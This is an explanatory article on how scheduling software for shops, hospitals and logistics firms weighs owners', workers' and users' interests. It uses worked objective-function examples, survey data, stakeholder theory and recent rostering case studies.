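# Specifying the goals of software that manages work: owners, workers and users

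## How software that manages work is given its goals

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do, wholly or partly, a manager's tasks, such as assigning work, scheduling shifts, monitoring and evaluating staff, setting pay and disciplining workers. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues proposed the term in 2015 for ride-hailing, where an app does the work of a dispatcher and a supervisor. Parent-Rocheleau and Parker (2021), in *Algorithms as work designers*, reviewed the research that followed and found that algorithms perform six management functions, in conventional firms as well as on platforms: monitoring, goal setting, performance management, scheduling, compensation and job termination. Some of these programs learn from data and others follow fixed if-then rules, but a rule-based rota program can control a working week as thoroughly as one that learns.

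Any program that chooses among schedules, tasks or routes needs a standard for comparing them. The firm that pays for the software, or the firm's supplier, usually writes that standard. The people who work to the schedule and the customers who depend on it have their own interests in what the standard takes into account.

### How common it is

Estimates of the share of workplaces that use software to manage work range from under a tenth to nine tenths, and much of the variation comes from differences in the survey questions. The highest figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, which surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90 per cent of managers in the United States said their firms had adopted at least one of 15 tools to instruct,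 monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79 per cent, and the figure for Japan was 40 per cent. The tools included software that only records working time, as well as software that allocates shifts or sanctions poor performance. The OECD attributes the high rates to this broad definition.

Workers report much less use of such software. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, interviewed 70,316 people across all 27 European Union member states in late 2024 and early 2025. It asked whether "automatic" systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did things that managers typically do. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24 per cent of workers had their shifts or working hours allocated automatically,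 and 21 per cent their tasks. Only 5 per cent said that a device set their pace of work, and only 7 per cent that they could automatically lose a shift because of a low rating. Automatic scheduling differed widely between countries, reaching 32 per cent of workers in Spain and 10 per cent in Greece.

Even the Joint Research Centre's figure of 24 per cent depends on how the question was worded. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) compares eight surveys. In one of them, the European Working Conditions Survey of 2024, 10 per cent of EU workers said that a computer program determined their work schedule to a large or some extent, which is less than half the Centre's share at about the same time. The Centre asked about hours allocated "via a digital device". An employee whose phone displays a rota that a manager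 drew up by hand might have said yes, although the question also mentioned little human input, which should have discouraged that answer.

The newest figures come from a survey of companies, published in October 2026 by Eurobarometer, the EU's polling programme. It covered small, medium-sized and slightly larger firms, and 42 per cent of them used AI (EUbusiness, *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI*, 2026). That share includes firms that use AI only to answer customers, so it doesn't show how many use it to manage work. Of the firms using AI, 30 per cent used it for logistics, planning and staff scheduling (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2026), which is about one in eight of all the firms surveyed. This is close to the result of a 2024 survey of more than 41,000 European workplaces, cited by Riso and colleagues, in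 which 9 per cent reported machines or computers that automatically allocate tasks, working time or shifts.

The OECD and the Joint Research Centre asked which tasks the software performs, but not what it is programmed to treat as a good result. Finding that out requires looking inside a program.

### One shop's weekly rota

Suppose that a small shop has four employees and opens six days a week. Its rota program can compare thousands of ways of filling the shifts. For each of them it computes three numbers. *W* is the wage bill in euros. *R* is the number of shifts that go to someone who asked for that time off. *Q* is the number of hours in which customers are likely to queue because too few people are at work. It then combines the three:

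Score = *W* + *a* × *R* + *b* × *Q*

The program looks for the rota with the lowest score. A formula like this, which software tries to minimise or maximise, is called an objective function. The numbers *a* and *b* are weights, which set how much each term counts relative to the others. Since wages are in euros, each weight can be read as a price. If *a* is 30, the program will add up to €30 in wages to spare one employee one unwanted shift.

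The program excludes some rotas before making this comparison. The shop may require that every employee has eleven hours of rest between shifts. This is a hard constraint, a condition that every acceptable solution must meet. If the same person locks up at ten in the evening and opens at seven the next morning, they have only nine hours of rest, so the rota is unacceptable however much it saves in wages. The requests for time off are soft constraints. The program may break them, but each breach adds a penalty of *a* to the score.

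Say that four of the rotas that pass the rest rule look like this:

| Rota | Wages (*W*) | Requests refused (*R*) | Hours with queues (*Q*) | Score if *a* = 10, *b* = 10 | Score if *a* = 30, *b* = 10 | Score if *a* = 30, *b* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1,800 | 5 | 8 | **1,930** | 2,030 | 2,190 |
| B | €1,860 | 2 | 8 | 1,960 | **2,000** | 2,160 |
| C | €1,950 | 2 | 2 | 1,990 | 2,030 | **2,070** |
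| D | €1,900 | 3 | 8 | 2,010 | 2,070 | 2,230 |

The three columns of scores use the same staff, customers and wage rates but different weights, so the winner changes. B costs €60 more than A and gives three fewer people an unwanted shift. That is €20 per person, so B beats A when *a* is above 20. C costs €90 more than B and has six fewer hours with queues. That is €15 per hour, so C beats B when *b* is above 15.

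No set of positive weights makes rota D the best choice, because B is cheaper, refuses fewer requests and makes customers queue no longer. Rotas A, B and C are Pareto-optimal, meaning that switching from any of them to another rota on the list can improve one of the three numbers only by making another worse. This is a weak recommendation, since A qualifies despite its five refusals simply because it is the cheapest. The formula also adds up refusals without regard to who bears them, so both of B's refusals may fall on the same person. A shop that minds this can cap the refusals per person, which is one of many ways of combining goals that hospitals have worked out for scheduling nurses.

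### Where else a goal comes in

The formula is the visible part of the goal, but much also depends on the numbers that go into it. Some of these, such as next week's queues, have to be forecast. Parent-Rocheleau and Parker describe shops that track customers through each zone of the floor, schedule staff according to forecast traffic and use the ratio of sales to traffic in appraising sales staff. Sensors collect customer data automatically, but data for *R* exist only if somebody asks employees what they want and keeps the answers up to date. A term without data stays at zero, whatever its weight. *Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025), from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, argues that administrative data alone cannot reveal preferences or a sense of fairness.

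Sales per visitor is a proxy measure, an easily recorded quantity used in place of the real goal, which here is good selling. An assistant who spends ten minutes talking a customer out of the wrong purchase helps the shop but lowers the ratio. Employees notice this, so a poor proxy changes their work as well as misrepresenting it. Parent-Rocheleau and Parker cite research on people who "work for data", putting their effort into the tasks that the system monitors and neglecting the others.

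Default settings matter because most people leave them alone. If a blank availability form means "free at any time", an employee who never filled it in has made no request, so the program counts every shift it gives them as welcome. If the weight *a* is zero when the shop installs the program, every shift counts as welcome for the entire staff until someone changes the weight.

That someone may not exist. Riso and colleagues note that outside software providers often introduce these systems, and the management teams that deploy them do not always fully understand them. A shop that rents a standard rota program adopts the vendor's template, including its list of what to count, and the owner may never have seen *a* or *b*. When the OECD asked managers who use algorithmic tools what problems they had observed, the most common answer, at 28 per cent, was unclear accountability after a wrong decision,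 and 27 per cent said they could not follow the logic of the tools' decisions or recommendations. Without a rule that assigns responsibility, the employer and the vendor can each blame the other. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) want the employer to remain responsible even when a vendor supplies the software, and vendors to answer for flawed systems.

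The manager can also override the result. EUbusiness reports that in the October Eurobarometer, 90 per cent of companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2 per cent of decisions were fully automated. Almost half of the companies did not trust automated systems with decisions about staff. On these figures, the objective function mostly produces a proposal. A manager who swaps two shifts because a worker's child is ill can take account of an interest that the function left out. The same power lets a manager favour some workers over others. In the OECD survey, American managers commonly believed that the software tools reduce bias in decisions, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or a net increase.

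The power to override the software is less useful when managers can't see the alternatives. A manager who is shown only rota A does not know that rota B would have spared three people an unwanted shift for €60. Companies also have reason to describe their managers as in charge, and researchers cannot tell from a survey of companies whether a manager weighs each proposal or just clicks to approve it.

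### Owners, workers and users

A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the system affects. For the shop, the stakeholders are chiefly the owner, the four employees and the users, meaning the people the work serves, who here are customers. Their interests partly coincide. For example, none of them gains from rota D. CEPS lists better task allocation, fewer accidents and less disruption of plans among the possible benefits of good software, and all of these can help both a firm and its staff.

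Once the shop has left D behind, somebody has to give something up. The owner pays for every step from A to B and from B to C. Customers' and employees' interests may also conflict. If the queues form on Saturday afternoon, when everybody asks for time off, shortening them means refusing more requests. Employees also compete with one another, since a shift that one of them avoids usually falls to a colleague. Someone therefore has to decide how to combine four people's wishes into "the workers' interest".

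CEPS argues in a commentary that most systems encode the employer's concerns, such as coverage rules, predicted demand and cost ceilings. It gives no count to support "most", but a plausible reason for the pattern is that firms care about speed and cost, which are easy to measure. It argues more broadly that the technology is neutral, and that whether it harms or benefits workers depends on what it optimises and who decides that.

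The survey evidence is compatible with this, but does not establish it. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues looked for links between working conditions and what they call algorithmic direction, the automatic allocation of hours, tasks and instructions. Its correlation was −0.04 with autonomy and 0.03 with stress, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one. These figures are averages over very different trades and countries, and the researchers warn against inferring causes from them. The averages would also combine software with benign goals and software with harsh ones, whose effects may have partly cancelled out. The roughly 2 per cent of workers subject to every form of digital monitoring and algorithmic management had clearly worse conditions, with more stress, less autonomy and less flexibility.

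### Whose interests the goal should serve

The choice of *a* and *b* is a small example of an old dispute about what a firm is for. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of the owners' side in a 1970 essay for *The New York Times Magazine*. He argued that executives are employees of the owners and owe them as much profit as they can make within the law and ethical custom. Money that an executive spends on some wider good would otherwise have gone to shareholders as profit, to customers as lower prices or to employees as higher wages. In Friedman's view, the executive is in effect imposing a tax without having been elected to do so.

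Friedman's position is less harsh on the shop's employees than it may sound. He made an exception for proprietors who run their own business, since they give away only their own money. He also accepted generosity that raises profit. If the extra €60 for rota B keeps people from leaving, a manager who cares only about profit will choose B anyway. In the rota's terms, Friedman's firm has one goal and some hard constraints, and workers' interests count only when the constraints protect them or when they affect profit.

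R. Edward Freeman, a management scholar, set out the main alternative in *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984). He defined a stakeholder as any group or individual who can affect, or is affected by, the achievement of a firm's objectives. He argued, largely on practical grounds, that a firm depends on employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as on capital, and that managers who attend only to shareholders will keep misjudging the other groups. A few years later, Freeman and William Evan added a moral argument. They argued that people with a stake in a firm have a right not to be treated merely as a means to someone else's end, and should therefore take part in deciding the firm's direction.

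Freeman's practical case is most persuasive in a shop still using rota D, where a manager who listens to the staff may find B and leave everybody at least as well off. It helps less with the choice between A and B. The financial economist Michael Jensen attacked it on this point in "Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function" (2001). Jensen argued that nobody can maximise two things at once unless they always rise and fall together. A manager told to maximise profit, market share and everything else desirable has no reasoned way to choose where they conflict, and so in effect has no objective. The shop's program would have the same problem. If it is told to minimise wages, refusals and queues all at once, A is best on wages, B and C tie on refusals, C is best on queues, and the program has no basis for choosing among them.

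Jensen also concluded that managers with several goals and no rule for trading one off against another can defend almost any decision, because almost any decision serves one of the goals. Neither owners nor anyone else can then hold them to account. His remedy was a single score, the firm's total long-run market value. He granted that no firm can raise that value for long while mistreating its employees or customers, so managers should look after them as far as doing so adds value. He justified this choice of score with a result from economics that society as a whole does best when every firm maximises its value, provided that there are no monopolies and no unpriced costs to outsiders.

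The stakeholder side can accept the logic and still reject the remedy, because a weighted sum is also a single score. With *a* at 30 and *b* at 10, the shop's program has a goal as definite as profit, and it picks B every time. A constraint can also make the goal definite. "Refuse no more than two requests, and then keep wages as low as possible" leads to B as well, without anyone having to put a price on a free Saturday. Herbert Simon suggested in 1964 that organisations work largely in this second way, and that what people call an organisation's goal is often just one of many conditions that a decision must satisfy. CEPS sees no technical reason to leave workers' wishes out of the objective function, and mentions ratings of tasks, preferred colleagues, weekly ranges of hours and minimum rest as inputs that a program could use.

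Jensen accepted that writing out a function of several goods resolves the conflict. His argument about maximising in two directions therefore counts against vague goals, but not against a precise goal that gives great weight to employees. The case for owners has to rest on his other arguments, and one of them, the result about society as a whole, is open to doubt in this example. A ruined weekend harms the employee, but it lowers the firm's market value only if the employee quits, asks for more pay or works less well. That may happen quickly where jobs are plentiful, but where they are scarce the employee may bear the harm for years.

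His worry about accountability is harder to answer, because someone has to choose the weights and constraints. An owner who sets *a* at 19 gets rota A and one who sets it at 21 gets rota B, yet both can truthfully say that the program takes account of staff requests. Unlike a manager's private sense of balance, a written number can be checked, but only by people who have access to it and some standing to object. The law fixes some of the hard constraints but leaves owners many choices within them. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. They want collective bargaining over the design of such systems as well as their introduction, since workers who hear about a program shortly before its installation have no real influence on it.

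Nearly two thirds of the managers in the OECD survey reported that their firms consult workers or their representatives about algorithmic tools. The trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC) found in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that the firms mainly meant consultation with managers.

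## Hospital rosters: staff requests as penalties in a cost function

A hospital ward needs nurses at all hours, and the nurses want particular days off, so whoever draws up the roster has to refuse some requests or leave some shifts short. Specialists in operational research, the field that applies mathematics to planning with limited resources, have worked on this "nurse rostering problem" since the 1970s. Many of their papers give the objective function in full, including the penalty for refusing a nurse's request.

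One such function comes from the Second International Nurse Rostering Competition, which researchers in Italy and Belgium ran in 2014 and 2015. Fifteen teams submitted programs. The test cases had between 30 and 120 nurses and covered four or eight weeks. Each program had to finalize one week's roster before it received the next week's staffing needs and requests.

### The competition's formula

*Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, 2015) sets four hard constraints. A nurse may work at most one shift a day. Every shift must have a minimum number of nurses for each skill. Only a nurse with the required skill may fill a place. No nurse may work a forbidden sequence of shifts, such as a late shift followed by an early one the next day.

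All the other conditions are soft constraints, with these penalties:

| Breach of a soft constraint | Points |
|---|---|
| Each nurse short of the optimal number on a shift | 30 |
| Each day too many or too few in a run of working days | 30 |
| Each day too many or too few in a run of the same kind of shift | 15 |
| Each day too many or too few in a run of days off | 30 |
| Each shift given to a nurse who asked not to work it | 10 |
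| Each half-worked weekend, for nurses whose contract says both days or neither | 30 |
| Each shift above or below the contract's total for the whole period | 20 |
| Each working weekend above the contract's maximum | 30 |

The formula does not include wages. The staffing penalty serves both the hospital and the patients, who are the users here. Most of the other penalties protect the nurses' contracts and rest. Nurses can ask not to work a particular shift, or any shift on a particular day. *The Second International Nurse Rostering Competition*, the organisers' later report by Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, notes that these requests "can be rejected". Refusing one carries the lowest penalty in the table.

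The weights work as exchange rates. A missing nurse adds 30 points to a roster's penalty, and a refused request adds 10. If nothing else in the roster changes, the program will refuse two requests in order to fill one missing place, because that lowers the total by 10 points. If filling the place takes three refusals, the rosters with and without the extra nurse tie, and if it takes four, the program leaves the place empty. By the same arithmetic, the program will refuse two requests in order to spare one nurse a broken weekend.

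This exchange rate applies only between the minimum and the optimal number of staff. Suppose a night shift has a minimum of four nurses and an optimum of six. The program will refuse as many requests as it takes to get from three nurses to four, because the minimum is a hard constraint. It will refuse two requests to get from five to six, but none to add a seventh, because a seventh nurse earns no points.

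The competition rules include a sample cost report for a four-week roster with a total of 1,695 points. Missing nurses account for 240 points, or eight empty places, and refused requests for 70, or seven refusals. Refused requests make up only about 4 per cent of the total, which could be because the program granted most requests or because the nurses made few. The formula also adds the same 10 points for every refusal, whether the nurse wanted to attend a funeral or had only a mild preference for a different day.

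Ceschia and colleagues took the constraints and weights from the academic literature, aiming to balance simplicity and realism. The nurses in the test cases were artificial, although the organisers modelled them on realistic patterns. This makes sense for a contest between search methods, since every team needs the same target. But no nurse had a say in whether refusing a requested day off should count a third as much as being one nurse short on the ward, and a hospital that copied the weights would adopt a staffing policy that nobody had designed for that hospital.

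### Four ways of combining goals

Adding up penalties is only one way of combining goals. Suppose that a ward has three possible rosters, and that *a* is the weight on a refused request:

| Roster | Cost | Requests refused | Score if *a* = 0.5 | Score if *a* = 1 | Score if *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | **105** | **110** | 120 |
| B | 106 | 6 | 109 | 112 | 118 |
| C | 110 | 0 | 110 | **110** | **110** |

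Roster B is Pareto-optimal. A is cheaper but refuses more requests, and C refuses fewer but costs more. A weighted sum has the form

minimise cost + *a* × refusals

and it never selects B. For B to beat A, 106 + 6*a* must be less than 100 + 10*a*, which requires *a* to be above 1.5. For B to beat C, 106 + 6*a* must be less than 110, which requires *a* to be below about 0.67. No number meets both conditions.

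This happens because the second step adds less cost per refusal avoided than the first. Going from A to B adds 6 to the roster's other costs and avoids four refusals, or 1.50 per refusal. Going from B to C adds 4 and avoids six, or about 0.67 per refusal. A weight high enough to justify the first step also justifies the second, so any weight that rules out A selects C.

Whether this is a fault depends on the ward's situation. If the ward faces the same choice every month, it can use A in two months out of five and C in the other three. Its average cost is then 106, the same as B's, and it refuses an average of four requests instead of six. But a ward that cannot spend more than 106 in any month can't use C, so B gives it the fewest refusals within its budget.

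A cap can select B. The ward limits one goal and optimises the other:

minimise cost, subject to refusals ≤ 6

A breaks the cap, and B has a lower cost than C. The cap is hard to choose. Fuchs, Schimmelpfeng and Brunner (2025) reviewed 97 papers in *A roadmap for integrating fairness in personnel planning and scheduling in hospitals* and note that a very tight limit may leave no possible roster, while a loose one may have no visible effect. A cap also does not lead the program to go below it. With a limit of six, the ward gets B even though a roster with a cost 4 higher would have granted every request.

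A program can also treat the employer's goals as limits. *Accommodating Employee Preferences in Algorithmic Worker-Workplace Allocation* (Haid, Stohrer and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for logistics firms that maximises the sum of the workers' preference scores, with staffing, qualifications and working hours as hard constraints. This is unusual, since minimising cost was still the most common goal in the 31 studies of staff allocation that the paper reviews.

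Strict ranking puts one goal entirely ahead of another:

minimise cost; then, among the rosters with the lowest cost, minimise refusals

Ranking cost first gives A, the opposite order gives C, and neither gives B. The lower-ranked goal only breaks ties, so if a fourth roster cost 101 and refused nobody, a ward that ranked cost first would still choose A and refuse ten requests to save 1. Fuchs and colleagues found hospital models that put efficiency first and others that put fairness first, though a weighted sum was the most common approach.

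The remaining method looks at individuals instead of totals. If *r*ᵢ is the number of requests refused to nurse *i*, the program makes the worst-off nurse as well off as possible:

minimise the largest *r*ᵢ

C wins on this test because it refuses nobody. But if C is too expensive, and A refuses one request each to ten nurses while B refuses three each to two nurses, the program picks A, because its worst-off nurse has one refusal rather than three. A still refuses four more requests in total. Fuchs and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for giving priority to the least advantaged. They object that judging a roster only by its worst-off person ignores how everyone else fares. One remedy in their review is to settle the worst-off person's position first, then the next worst-off person's, and so on.

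A hospital can also postpone the choice of method. A few of the models in the review compute a set of Pareto-optimal rosters and let the planner pick one. On this ward, the planner would see A, B and C side by side and know what it would take to avoid each refusal.

### When the same nurse is refused again

Like the shop's formula, the competition's formula doesn't account for how refusals are distributed among staff. Three refused requests add 30 penalty points whether they come from three nurses or one. According to Fuchs and colleagues, hospital models most often measure fairness with sums of this kind, which often contradict the idea of fairness set out in the same papers.

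Squaring each nurse's number of refusals before adding them up changes this. If three nurses have one refusal each, the penalty is 10 × (1² + 1² + 1²) = 30. If one nurse has all three, it is 10 × 3² = 90. A nurse's first refusal adds 10 points, the second 30 and the third 50. To fill a missing place worth 30 points, the program will still refuse a first request from each of two nurses, but it will no longer refuse a third request from the same nurse. Total refusals may rise, because the program will choose four refusals spread over four nurses, at 40 points, rather than three for one nurse. Squaring also makes the problem harder to solve.

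A formula that starts afresh with every roster can still be unfair to a nurse over a year. If the solution with the lowest penalty each month is to refuse the requests of the one nurse with a rare skill, the program will refuse them every month. The competition carried some history from week to week, including each nurse's total shifts and working weekends, but no count of refused requests. Of the 97 papers that Fuchs and colleagues reviewed, 85 measured fairness within a single roster and only 15 measured it over a longer period, with a few doing both.

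The usual remedy is to give each nurse a personal weight that depends on past treatment. Let *h*ᵢ be the number of requests that nurse *i* has had refused in earlier rosters. The program could then

minimise the sum of 10 × (1 + *h*ᵢ) × *r*ᵢ over all nurses

Refusing a nurse with two past refusals now adds 30 points to the roster's penalty, while refusing a colleague with none adds 10. If both want Christmas off and only one can have it, the nurse with two refusals gets it. If the hospital calculates the score from the latest roster alone, refusals from earlier rosters have no effect. Some hospitals use no weights and let staff take turns choosing first.

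In *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024) consider a department that has three courses to assign between two lecturers, one of whom has taught 8.5 courses over the past four semesters and the other 3.5. They divide the gap between the two loads by the total number of courses and subtract the result from 1 to get a fairness score. Splitting the three courses equally looks perfectly fair if the department considers only the new semester, but over all five semesters the gap is 5 out of 15 courses and the score is 0.67. Giving all three to the lecturer who has taught less cuts the gap to 2 and raises the score to 0.87.

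Torres and colleagues also give older semesters less weight, reasoning that people attach more importance to recent events. If each semester counts for half as much as the one after it, the score reaches 0.99 after five semesters of equal teaching. If each counts for nine tenths as much, reaching that score takes 26 semesters. In both cases, the lecturer who taught five extra courses never gets a lighter load to make up for them. The score improves only because those courses count for less as time passes, so an employer could make its record look fair by giving past semesters very little weight.

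Keeping a record of refusals can also encourage staff to make tactical requests. A nurse who expects a request for New Year's Eve to fail could make it anyway, to build up credit for the summer. Fuchs and colleagues warn that staff may misstate their wishes when those wishes affect the roster, and found no thorough study of how easily people can manipulate such systems.

Staff also disagree about what fair treatment is. At one hospital in the review, nine physicians were given a choice of methods: six chose one that treated everyone alike, and three chose one that took account of individual characteristics. A similar disagreement arises in ride-hailing, where keeping passengers' waits short competes with dividing income equally among drivers.

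### Two recent evaluations

Researchers often judge a computed roster by the same objective function that the software used to produce it. *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Meier, Boeckmann and Thielen, 2025) cites a study in which computed rosters improved on manual ones by more than 60 per cent on this measure. A human planner with different goals would do badly on it. Evidence from rosters that people have worked is more useful, but it is scarce because few published models have reached everyday use.

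In *A preference‐integrated optimization system for medical physics shift scheduling*, Rosen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report on more than two years of such use at the University of Michigan. The staff were 23 medical physicists, who check radiotherapy equipment and treatment plans. They had previously claimed shifts in a shared calendar, first come, first served. This favoured whoever saw the email first, and trainees had to wait several days longer than everyone else. Under the new system, a program assigns the shifts after each physicist has marked every half-day as unavailable, available but not preferred, available, or preferred.

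Between January 2024 and February 2026 the program assigned 4,980 shifts. Of these, 42 per cent fell in slots the physicist had marked as preferred, 53 per cent in slots marked as available and 5 per cent in slots marked as not preferred. Nobody had to work in a slot marked as unavailable. The headline figure, a 95 per cent match with physicists' preferences and availability, combines the first two groups. More than half of all assignments were merely acceptable to the person who got them.

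The department collected no data from before the change and had no comparison group, but the physicists' own entries provide a rough baseline. Of the slots they did not mark as unavailable, they marked about 23 per cent as preferred, 59 per cent as available and 18 per cent as not preferred. A program that picked at random from these slots would therefore have scored around 82 per cent on the headline measure. The real program did clearly better, mainly because it assigned fewer unwanted shifts (5 per cent, compared with an expected 18). Users and managers reported greater satisfaction and fewer disputes, but the department did not run a formal survey.

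The Michigan objective function combines several of the methods described above. Coverage, availability and each person's workload are hard constraints. An unwanted shift adds about 0.3 to the score, a preferred shift subtracts about 0.3, and an early shift straight after a late one adds 1,000. The busiest scheduling period had 450 shifts, so no improvement in preferences could make up for a single late-to-early sequence. The weighted sum therefore works as a strict ranking. The formula has no term for how unwanted shifts are spread among the staff. Two physicists received more of them than their colleagues, though both had also marked more slots as not preferred.

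Members of the department designed the formula. The clinical director, the division director and some faculty volunteers run the scheduling and update each person's workload target. The physicists fill in their own calendars, but the people running the system decide how much those entries count.

Demircioğlu and Mutlu (2026), in *A Goal Programming Model for Nurse Shift Scheduling Incorporating Flexible Constraints*, studied the operating rooms of a public hospital in Türkiye. They interviewed all 37 permanent nurses and the head nurse, but not the seven subcontracted nurses, who worked the 16-hour and 24-hour duties. They turned recurring complaints into general rules instead of collecting individual requests. The complaints were about too many nights in one week, day shifts straight after nights, and unequal numbers of working days.

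The researchers set the weights in consultation with the head nurse alone. A roster receives a penalty of 500 points for breaking a rest period after a long duty, 100 for each working day outside a range of 18 to 20 a month, 80 for each night above two a week, and 60 for a day shift straight after a night. The subcontracted nurses were not consulted, but they received the strongest protection because their rest periods are based on national regulations. The program would still break one rest period to avoid seven excess nights, which add up to 560 points.

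The study compared a computed 28-day roster with the one the head nurse drew up by hand for December 2025. Nurses worked between 14 and 26 days in the manual roster and between 18 and 20 in the computed one. Day shifts straight after nights fell from about three a week to none, and broken rest periods fell from at least seven a week to none. However, the computed roster met average staffing needs on paper, while the manual one had to work in a real month. The computed roster also still divided night work unequally, with between one and eight nights per nurse.

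Demircioğlu and Mutlu then raised and lowered the weights by up to 50 per cent. The program still met every goal, because the department had enough staff, at least on paper, to satisfy them all at once. The weights would start to matter if nurses left or the number of operations rose. With the goals removed and only the hard constraints in place, the program produced an equal but useless roster in which every nurse worked all 28 days.

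### Who can choose a weight

Meier and colleagues want hospitals, rather than programmers, to choose the weights. Their web application for scheduling physicians, which one cardiology department already uses every day, lets hospital staff without mathematical training set up the rules, including the penalty for having too few people on a ward. This makes the weights easier to change, but only for people with access to the settings.

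These people may have little preparation for the task. *Nurse rostering* used interviews with 24 nurses who draw up rosters at three hospitals in Victoria, Australia. It describes them as untrained for the role and unaware of official guidance on fatigue. Mihaylov, Smet and Vanden Berghe observe that even experienced practitioners often find it unintuitive to set weights by hand. When these researchers compared how important nurses said various rules were with how often real rosters made by hand broke them, the two did not match.

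The mismatch may arise because nurses find it hard to express their priorities as numbers, or because the people who make the rosters have other priorities. Mihaylov and colleagues tried to extract weights automatically from the data. If the second explanation is right, weights derived from past rosters would build the planners' priorities into the software, and the nurses' stated priorities would count for no more than before.

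Changing a weight is now as simple as writing a sentence. *MAPLE* (2026) tests a planning program built on a language model with a roster for 38 nurses. One instruction reads "Fairness becomes more important after a staff survey" and specifies an increase of 8 in the fairness weight. Another raises the weight on preferences by 10. In the competition's formula, an increase of 10 would double the penalty for a refused request, and the program would then refuse at most one request, instead of two, to fill a missing place. A staff survey can show that nurses want more fairness, but someone still has to decide how much to raise the weight.

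## Scheduling tools designed with shift workers and hotel housekeepers

In the hospital examples, planners and researchers mostly decided which of the staff's wishes the software would take into account. Other research teams have started by asking the workers. Some use preference elicitation, which is any procedure for finding out what people want in a form software can use. Others use participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help design it. The projects described here are small, with 15 to 75 participants each.

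### The Munich prototype

The logistics tool that maximises workers' preference scores comes from the Technical University of Munich. Before presenting it, Haid and colleagues reviewed other papers and found that employee satisfaction was the most common goal after cost. Few of the papers aimed for fairness, and most produced only a single schedule.

The tool starts with a questionnaire that takes five to ten minutes. Four questions each offer two options, and the worker ticks one. The worker then divides 100 points among the four questions according to how much each one matters. Haid and colleagues give this example:

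| Question | Worker's choice | Points | Job A matches | Job B matches | Job C matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Coordinating and communicating | 15 | Yes | No | No |
| Role | Strategic planning | 40 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Team | Working with outsiders | 25 | Yes | No | No |
| Travel | Rarely | 20 | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **100** | **100** | **0** | **60** |

A job earns the points for every question on which it matches the worker's choice. If *p*ₑⱼ is the score that worker *e* gives job *j*, and *x*ₑₛⱼ is 1 when the worker does that job in shift *s* and 0 otherwise, the program will

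maximise the sum of *x*ₑₛⱼ × *p*ₑⱼ over all workers, shifts and jobs

This formula leaves out wages and represents the employer's interests through hard constraints on staffing, qualifications and hours. Job rotation, which reduces the strain of repetitive movements, is only a soft constraint based on each worker's stated wish for variety, so a worker who dislikes changing jobs may get little of this protection. Like the hospitals' simple sums, the formula does not account for the distribution of poor matches among the staff. Haid and colleagues left fairness to future work.

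*Development of human-centered scheduling in logistics* (Haid, Berchtel and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials of a scheduling tool with real staff. The first version, tested on invented data, had taken about a minute to schedule 100 workers. One trial involved 15 people in the packing and dispatch department of a hinge manufacturer in the summer of 2022. Their supervisor had always drawn up the weekly plan by hand, without considering which tasks people preferred. The researchers visited the site, listed 14 workplaces and wrote questions about the work environment, computer work, teamwork and physical activity. The other trial used the shift requests of 30 hospital doctors.

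The researchers call the results of both trials "promising". At the hinge firm, though, preferences could affect only part of the plan. Two people were trained in dispatching, four in loading and one in storing. Whenever there were goods to store, the program had to assign that one person, whatever their score for the job. It had more choice at the other 11 workplaces, which required no special training.

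### Choosing between pairs of schedules

The Munich questionnaire works best for people who already know what they want and can express it in points. Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, built a tool for people who may still need to work out what they want. They interviewed nine shift workers and two managers to learn what matters in a schedule, then had 25 other shift workers try the tool. The largest group of these, 11 people, worked in fast food.

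Each worker built two models. One described the schedules they would like, using features such as shift times and lengths, weekly hours, weekend work, and whether they work the same days each week. The other described how a manager should decide who gets a shift, using features such as a colleague's reliability, performance and seniority, whether the colleague had volunteered for unpopular shifts, and whether they had recently received fewer hours than they asked for.

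For individual tasks, such as working at the till, the tool used ranking. Workers answered nine questions about each task, covering stress, physical risk and freedom to make decisions, among other things, and then put the tasks in order. Lee and colleagues recommend ranking for people with settled opinions. Of the 18 participants who worked as cashiers, six ranked till work as their favourite task and five as their least favourite, so a manager who assumed that everybody found it equally unpleasant would misjudge many of them.

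For schedules, the tool used pairwise comparison. Workers first rated the importance of each feature. They then saw two schedules at a time and picked one, on average 28 times. A statistical model looked for the weights that best explained these choices. A model of this kind gives each schedule a score, which is the weighted sum of its features, and assumes that

probability of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

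The probability is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and about 88 per cent if X scores two points more. At the end, workers saw the learned weights next to the ones they had stated and chose the set that represented them better.

The comparisons changed some people's minds. One woman first rated total hours and a regular number of working days highest. After seeing the learned weights, she agreed that working only on weekdays mattered most to her and that total hours came second to last. Fifteen of the 25 workers chose the learned weights for their schedule model, and 21 chose them for the model of fair management. Lee and colleagues suggest that many shift workers have never had a reason to form detailed preferences, because employers ask only about their availability.

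The workers' approval is weak evidence that the learned weights were right. The schedule models predicted only 56 per cent of choices correctly, and guessing would get about half right. Workers paid more attention to whether the weights looked plausible than to the models' accuracy. Lee and colleagues think schedule preferences are too complex for their method, which could not handle conditional preferences well, such as a student wanting evening shifts only on days without a morning class.

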